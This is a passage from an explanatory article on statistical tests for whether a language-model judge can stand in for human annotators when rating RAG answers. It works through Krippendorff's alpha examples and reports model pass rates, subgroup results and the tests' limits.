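If alpha among the human annotators is 0.90, replacing one annotator's labels with the model's may lower it by at most 0.01, or by at most 0.08 if alpha is 0.20. The margin is proportionally smaller for larger panels, because one swapped label affects them less.

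The next table shows a single draw from a very small invented dataset, where S means supported and U means unsupported.

| Statement | Human panel | Label removed | Model's label | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S S S | S | S | S S S |
| 2 | S S S | S | S | S S S |
| 3 | S S U | S | S | S S U |
| 4 | U U U | U | U | U U U |
| 5 | U U S | U | U | U U S |
| 6 | S S S | S | U | S S U |

In the human panels, two of the six statements have one dissenting label, so two thirds of the label pairs for these statements differ. Observed disagreement is therefore (2 × 2/3) / 6 = 0.222. The panels contain 12 S labels and 6 U labels, so the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 12 × 6 / (18 × 17) = 0.471. Alpha is 1 − 0.222/0.471 = 0.53.

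In the mixed panels, three statements have a dissenting label, and the two labels occur 11 and 7 times. Observed disagreement is 0.333 and expected disagreement is 0.503, so alpha is 0.34. The swap lowered alpha by 0.19, which is more than the margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.53) = 0.05, so this draw counts against the model.

Six statements are far too few for a stable result. Another sample might not have included the dissenting labels on statements 3 and 5, and without them alpha would have risen to 0.78.

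AltRA-Test is also better at rejecting the metric that marks everything as supported. In the earlier example, the annotators agreed completely, so alpha was 1 and the margin was zero. Swapping in the metric's labels would lower alpha to 0.48, so the metric would clearly fail.

### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, they passed in 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

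The figure of 95 is probably too high because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same items they used for the test. Their proof that the test limits false passes to about 5% in large samples doesn't account for choosing the prompt this way.

About 100 items were often enough. For models that passed with 300 items, the smallest sample with which they also passed had a median size of 111. This leaves out models that would have needed more than 300 items. Binary labels, which are common for faithfulness, require more items. In simulations with 200 items, models that were more accurate than the annotators passed 82% of the time with two possible labels, compared with at least 98% with four or more.

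One of the image datasets has independently established correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts against them. They tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on this dataset. Nine were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of those passed. All 36 of the less accurate combinations failed.

### No RAG data among the 20 datasets

None of the 20 datasets in this study contains RAG output. The closest are SummEval, where the task was to rate overall summary quality, and ChaosNLI, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels swapped in, alpha rose from 0.60 to 0.65 on SummEval and from 0.28 to 0.31 on ChaosNLI. These results are encouraging, but overall summary quality covers more than factual support, and checking a claim against several long passages is harder than comparing two sentences.

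Most of the RAG studies described so far had only two annotators per item, too few for AltRA-Test and fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. *Judge's Verdict* and *The Coverage Illusion* each had three, but the annotators in *The Coverage Illusion* had an alpha close to zero for faithfulness. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that chose labels at random never passed when alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. The CrowdRAG-25 workers had a mean alpha of 0.19 before filtering, just under the recommended minimum.

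For either test, a RAG metric's output must be on the annotators' scale, so a cosine-based relevancy score needs cut-offs like those in the ragR study. Calderon and colleagues also suggest comparing ranks if only the order matters. Both tests treat items as independent, so AltRA-Test should resample whole questions when the items are statements.

### One task and one annotator's place

A pass applies only to the task, data, model and prompt that the team tested. In Calderon and colleagues' skin-lesion dataset, all the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A faithfulness metric that passes on product manuals could fail on legal contracts, and its pass isn't evidence that a response relevancy metric would pass too. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for all the comparisons together, which would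 be 15 comparisons for three annotators in each of five domains.

Passing the test also supports replacing only one annotator, not a whole panel. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.60, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of about 0.82. A metric that is only as good as one annotator would be less reliable than that average.

The model's mistakes may also be more systematic than people's. Different annotators' errors partly cancel out over many answers, but a model that is slightly too lenient will be too lenient on all of them. A team that mainly needs an accurate average can keep a few human labels and use them to correct the metric.

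### When a minority of annotators disagrees

Both tests compare the model with the group, so a model can pass even if it consistently disagrees with a minority. Omar and colleagues examined this with DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the panels came from all the annotators. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

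All these failures were narrow. With 13 tests, even a good model has a fair chance of failing one, so the result justifies collecting more labels from those groups but doesn't prove a serious mismatch.

Omar and colleagues also propose an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, which rejects models that raise agreement too much as well as those that lower it. That version is useful if the labels should preserve real differences of opinion, but it needs many more items. In simulations, models exactly as accurate as people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. Calderon and colleagues suggest adapting the alt-test to give more weight to particular annotators, or to items that only one person flagged.

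For RAG, differences of opinion matter most for response relevancy, since users may reasonably want different amounts of detail. For faithfulness, the dissenting annotator may be the most careful reader. On the ragR policy brief, for example, one annotator was much stricter than the other. If two lenient annotators had outnumbered the strict one, a lenient model would have passed more easily. A third person should check the disputed statements before the team treats the majority as correct.

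### Errors that annotators share

Neither test can detect a mistake that all the annotators make. If they all overlook a contradiction between an answer and its source, a model that flags the contradiction will agree with them less than one that misses it. This matters in practice because trained TREC assessors sometimes missed supporting text in long passages.

Omar and colleagues accept that this limits any test based on human labels, but they found AltRA-Test fairly robust in simulations. They biased the simulated annotators' errors towards the same wrong label, but not the model's. AltRA-Test passed 91% of the models that were more accurate than the annotators and 2% of those that were less accurate, while the alt-test passed 90% and 18%. However, each simulated annotator was right at least half the time on every item, so the simulations don't cover errors that most people miss, such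 as a subtle mistake in a medical answer that only a specialist would catch.

A team can look for such errors by including some items with known answers. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the alt-test for this purpose. It compares the model and each annotator with the correct label and sets the margin to zero.

### With only one expert

Many teams have only one specialist, whose time is too expensive for thousands of labels. For this case, Calderon and colleagues adapt the alt-test by recruiting non-experts to label the same items as the specialist, then comparing the model and each non-expert with the specialist's labels. The result helps the team decide whether to use the model or hire a non-expert to label the remaining outputs. This method would have supplied the comparison between lay people and specialists that was missing from the dietetics and mental health study by Szymanski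 and colleagues.

The result depends heavily on whom the team recruits, because careless non-experts make almost any model look good. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask researchers to describe the annotators in detail and publish their labels. A model can also beat the non-experts and still not be good enough to use. For example, if it matches the specialist on 65% of answers and the non-experts match on 55%, both are poor choices. Because the specialist's labels are the only standard, any mistakes in them count as correct answers. Having a second specialist label even 50 items would give some idea of how common those mistakes are.
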